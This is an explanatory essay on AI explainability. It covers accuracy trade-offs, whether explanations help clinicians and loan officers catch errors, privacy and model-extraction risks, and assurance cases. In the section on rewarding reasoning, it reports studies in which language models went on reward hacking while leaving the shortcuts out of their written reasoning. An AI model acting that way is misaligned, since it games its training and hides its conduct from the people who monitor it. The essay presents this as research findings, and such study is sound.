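Explanation and robustness can support each other. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward writes that interpretability can be used to find a model's weaknesses and gaps in its data. McDermid and colleagues write that making a model more robust can improve the quality of its feature attributions. Problems arise when an organisation pursues explanation for its own sake and stops checking whether the system works.

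### Whether readable models are less accurate

If readable models made more mistakes, requiring them would cause some people to lose money or even their lives. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they often don't in a 2019 article urging developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She wrote that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well on properly prepared tables of data with meaningful features. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and a large enough group of them is likely to include a simple one.

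Rudin also objected to post-hoc explanations. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

The evidence from lending favours Rudin. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO and several universities held a competition to explain black-box models of homeowners' credit. Rudin's team found that neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on the competition's data, so it submitted an interpretable model instead.

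Results from medical records are similar. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for predicting patients' diagnoses or outcomes. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. It looked better in the 137 with a high risk of bias, which suggests that some of its reputation came from weak study designs. The readable pneumonia model was also slightly better than a random forest at ranking patients by risk (0.857 against 0.846, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

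Readable models that perform well are harder to build for images. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built neural networks that first identify features people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then answer using only those features. On knee X-rays, these networks graded arthritis at least as well as a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. People must also label the features in the training images. For open-ended work with text, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

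McDermid and colleagues know Rudin's argument but think organisations have to trade performance against explainability case by case, because interpretable models are less powerful than many alternatives. The evidence above supports that claim for images, sound and text, but not for most credit data. A bank that wants to use a black box for ordinary loan applications should first have to show that the black box outperforms a well-built additive model.

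#### The case for reliability over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, whether a system works should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding why it helps. Theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong, so London trusts careful trials more than plausible explanations. He wants regulators to approve a system only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate.

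The philosopher Scott Robbins argued that the need for an explanation should depend on the decision and its consequences, not on what made the decision. If a system flags a mole as probable cancer, for example, a biopsy can confirm or rule this out without anyone looking inside the model. Robbins also argued that people can reject a bad reason for a machine's decision only if they know which reasons are acceptable. If they know that, they could write the rules themselves and would not need machine learning.

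People can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. When doctors saw that a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, they knew at once that something was wrong, though they could not have written an accurate model by hand.

London's argument is strong where a trial can reproduce the conditions of use and give results quickly. If a readable model misses 8% of tumours and a black box misses 5%, a health service that insists on the readable one will miss 300 more of every 10,000 tumours. But a model that is accurate on past records can still be dangerous, as with the asthma pattern, and a trial might have exposed that danger only after harming some patients.

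London's argument is about medical decisions and applies poorly to lending, where results arrive slowly and are missing for applicants the bank refused. The law also requires banks to give applicants reasons, however accurate their models are. These differences limit how far others can extend his conclusion more than they weaken his argument about medicine.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

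Laws and company policies often rely on a person to catch a system's errors, and explanations are supposed to help that person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts reliance on AI as appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. This definition separates good oversight from mere trust, since a loan officer who approves whatever the model approves relies on it completely but catches none of its mistaken approvals.

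In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the best-known test of whether a readable model helps its users. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Only some participants could see the weight the model gave each feature. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more closely when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at correcting the model's large error about an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

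#### A trial with biased diagnostic models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately faulty models in a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to OR Manager's *Study* (2023). They diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure, and each saw six AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a biased one. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray with the most influential areas highlighted.

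| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.5% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 64.0% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by eleven points. The explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though they accurately showed clinicians a sign of the model's fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

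Wrong advice is hard to resist, with or without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in hospitals, but they do suggest that experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong advice.

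#### More agreement without better judgement

Recent experiments outside medicine suggest that more detailed advice mainly makes people agree with the AI more. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

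*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave AI suggestions about tutoring decisions to tutors and lay participants. Both groups made more wrong decisions when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they saw no suggestion. When suggestions were only labeled as coming from an AI, tutors followed wrong ones less often than lay participants did (66% versus 76% of the time). When suggestions came with written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so expert review may be a weaker safeguard when AI suggestions include written reasoning.

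*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November 2026, makes it possible to work out what this pattern costs. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Between the plainest and the richest form of advice, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, *g* the gain in following correct advice and *l* the loss in overriding wrong advice, overall accuracy changes by

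$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l=0.75\times 9.6-0.25\times 8.4=5.1$$

Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% because the AI was usually right, not because people had become better at judging it. Someone who always followed its advice would have been right 75% of the time.

In every 100 decisions, the richer advice prevented about 7.2 rejections of correct advice but added about 2.1 acceptances of wrong advice. It therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Missing a cancer could easily be that much more harmful than doing an unnecessary second scan.

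#### When explanations do help

Explanations have helped in some experiments, usually where people could check them quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations reduced people's over-reliance on an AI when solving difficult mazes, if the explanations made the answer much easier to verify. In 2024 Julian Senoner and colleagues tested highlighted images with factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists reading chest X-rays. Adding the highlighting to the AI's advice raised the workers' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7, counting faulty and normal cases equally.

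A worker who sees a highlighted scratch can check whether it is on the product. A loan officer who reads that "length of residence" lowered a score can confirm the number of years, but that doesn't tell her whether this applicant will default. It would help her more if the explanation cited something that could be wrong, such as a missed payment she could look up.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Highlighted images tended to improve clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that showed similar past cases or named recognisable medical features. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases without AI, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with both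 advice and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, so nearly all the measurable benefit came from the advice.

Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They also excluded 90 papers, mainly because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Developers of medical systems have evidently often assumed a benefit they could have tested. A hospital or bank can run the most useful test itself by planting wrong advice among real cases and counting how often staff catch it with and without explanations.

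### What detailed explanations can give away

Martens and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, which reveals a threshold the bank regards as proprietary. One such explanation reveals little about the model, but thousands could reveal most of it, because each shows where acceptance begins for a different kind of applicant.

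How much an explanation reveals depends on its form. Suppose a linear credit model has 30 weights and a constant. An outsider who sees only scores would need at least 31 well-chosen applications to work them all out. If each explanation states how fast the score changes with each input, one explanation reveals all 30 weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations of this type also make it much easier to reconstruct simple neural networks. A competitor could use a reconstructed model to avoid the cost of developing its own, and someone planning to deceive the bank could practise on it unobserved.

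Explanations can also expose the people in the training data, most directly when they cite similar past cases. Other explanations can do so indirectly, because a model often behaves a little differently on records it was trained on, and an explanation may make the difference easier to detect. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found in 2021 that some feature attributions helped an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive, for instance if every record came from a clinic for one disease. They also found that explanations based on past cases put unusual people and members of minorities at particular risk, because a model relies more on a record that has few others like it.

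Several things limit these risks in practice. A loan applicant normally gets one explanation, about her own file, and would have to submit many applications to learn much about the model. A provider can limit how many explanations each customer may request, round the figures, and use invented or combined cases instead of real ones. It can also add random noise to the training process or to the explanations, which can set a mathematical limit on what anyone learns about one person. But noise makes the model less accurate or the explanation less faithful, and the loss tends to be greatest for small groups.

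These risks are a better argument against giving everyone unlimited detailed explanations than against explaining individual decisions. Secrecy is also a poor substitute for robustness, because a fraud check that stops working as soon as people learn one threshold will probably fail eventually, whether or not the organisation explains its decisions.

### Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks

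Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers, or other models they use as monitors, read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text can be useful even though it is incomplete. The hint experiments described earlier found that models often leave out what influenced them. In October 2026 Google published an example of how training can make the text less useful.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the known tests and fails on everything else. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the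 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became rarer. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

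To see the effect on someone who reads the reasoning, suppose the model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks at the start, the 26% increase applies to this number, and the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take.

| Out of 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 252 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| Tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 822 | 840 |
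| Share of those tasks that contain one anyway | 2.7% | 10.9% |

The reasoning looks slightly cleaner at the end, but clean reasoning is now four times as likely to accompany a shortcut. A count of words about shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A model can learn to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning without any plan to deceive. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, the second option keeps that reward, so training favours it. The reasoning was informative before the penalty was added because training neither rewarded nor penalised mentioning a shortcut.

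One small accidental run is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in March 2025 from a deliberate experiment. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Dario Amodei advises keeping interpretability results out of training for similar reasons.

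The problem comes from rewarding an explanation's appearance. A developer could instead reward accuracy, for example by using the test suggested earlier for refusal letters, in which the cited fact is changed and the model is rerun. Better wording alone can't pass that test, though training might still produce explanations that do well on the particular changes tested. Banks can make the same mistake without training a language model. If a bank judges its refusal letters by how few complaints they produce, a soothing, vague letter may score better than an accurate one that tells the applicant what to dispute.

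### Explanation as evidence in a safety case

In aviation and other industries where failures can kill, engineers often have to produce an assurance case before anyone may use a system. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York think explanations should be part of the evidence for machine learning systems. They do not expect checks on these systems to become as rigorous as those on conventional software, which they see as a reason explanation may come to matter more.

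Their own example is a system that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They trained two kinds of neural network on 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on 231 others. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, a difference of one or two patients, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, then showed that the networks relied on different facts. The slightly less accurate one gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things a doctor would consider, such as the patient's depth of breathing and the ventilator settings. The other gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because removing a protected characteristic from a model's reasoning rarely removes the risk of bias. A regulator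 could use the attributions to decide what to ask, but would need further tests, including results for each group of patients, to get answers.

The evidence for such a system might fit together like this:

| Claim in the safety case | Main evidence | What explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate for this hospital's patients | Tests on separate records from the hospital | Whether it relies on medically sensible facts |
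| It stays accurate when conditions change | Tests with altered inputs, and monitoring after launch | A warning that it depends on something likely to change |
| Staff notice when it is wrong | Trials with planted errors | Details that staff can check at the bedside |
| The hospital can investigate an accident | Logs, stored inputs and the model version in use | Which inputs drove the prediction |

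The timing of an explanation also matters. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a running explanation would help someone in a self-driving car, who may have no time to read it. They think a more powerful model could be justified there if investigators can still analyse its behaviour after an accident. According to Ward, a project that can tolerate an accident but must account for it afterwards needs explanations of particular events, while one that can't tolerate an accident needs a model transparent enough for engineers to predict what it will do.

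McDermid and colleagues also insist that explanation methods cannot justify a system, because an attribution describes what a model did and not why people chose its data, its design and its balance between kinds of error. They suggest that explanations of critical predictions could be used to update the safety case after launch. If the ventilator model began to rely heavily on a measurement from a newly installed machine, the hospital would have a reason to retest the model before its accuracy visibly fell. A reassuring explanation should carry less weight than an alarming one, since a model whose explanations look sensible can still fail when its inputs change.
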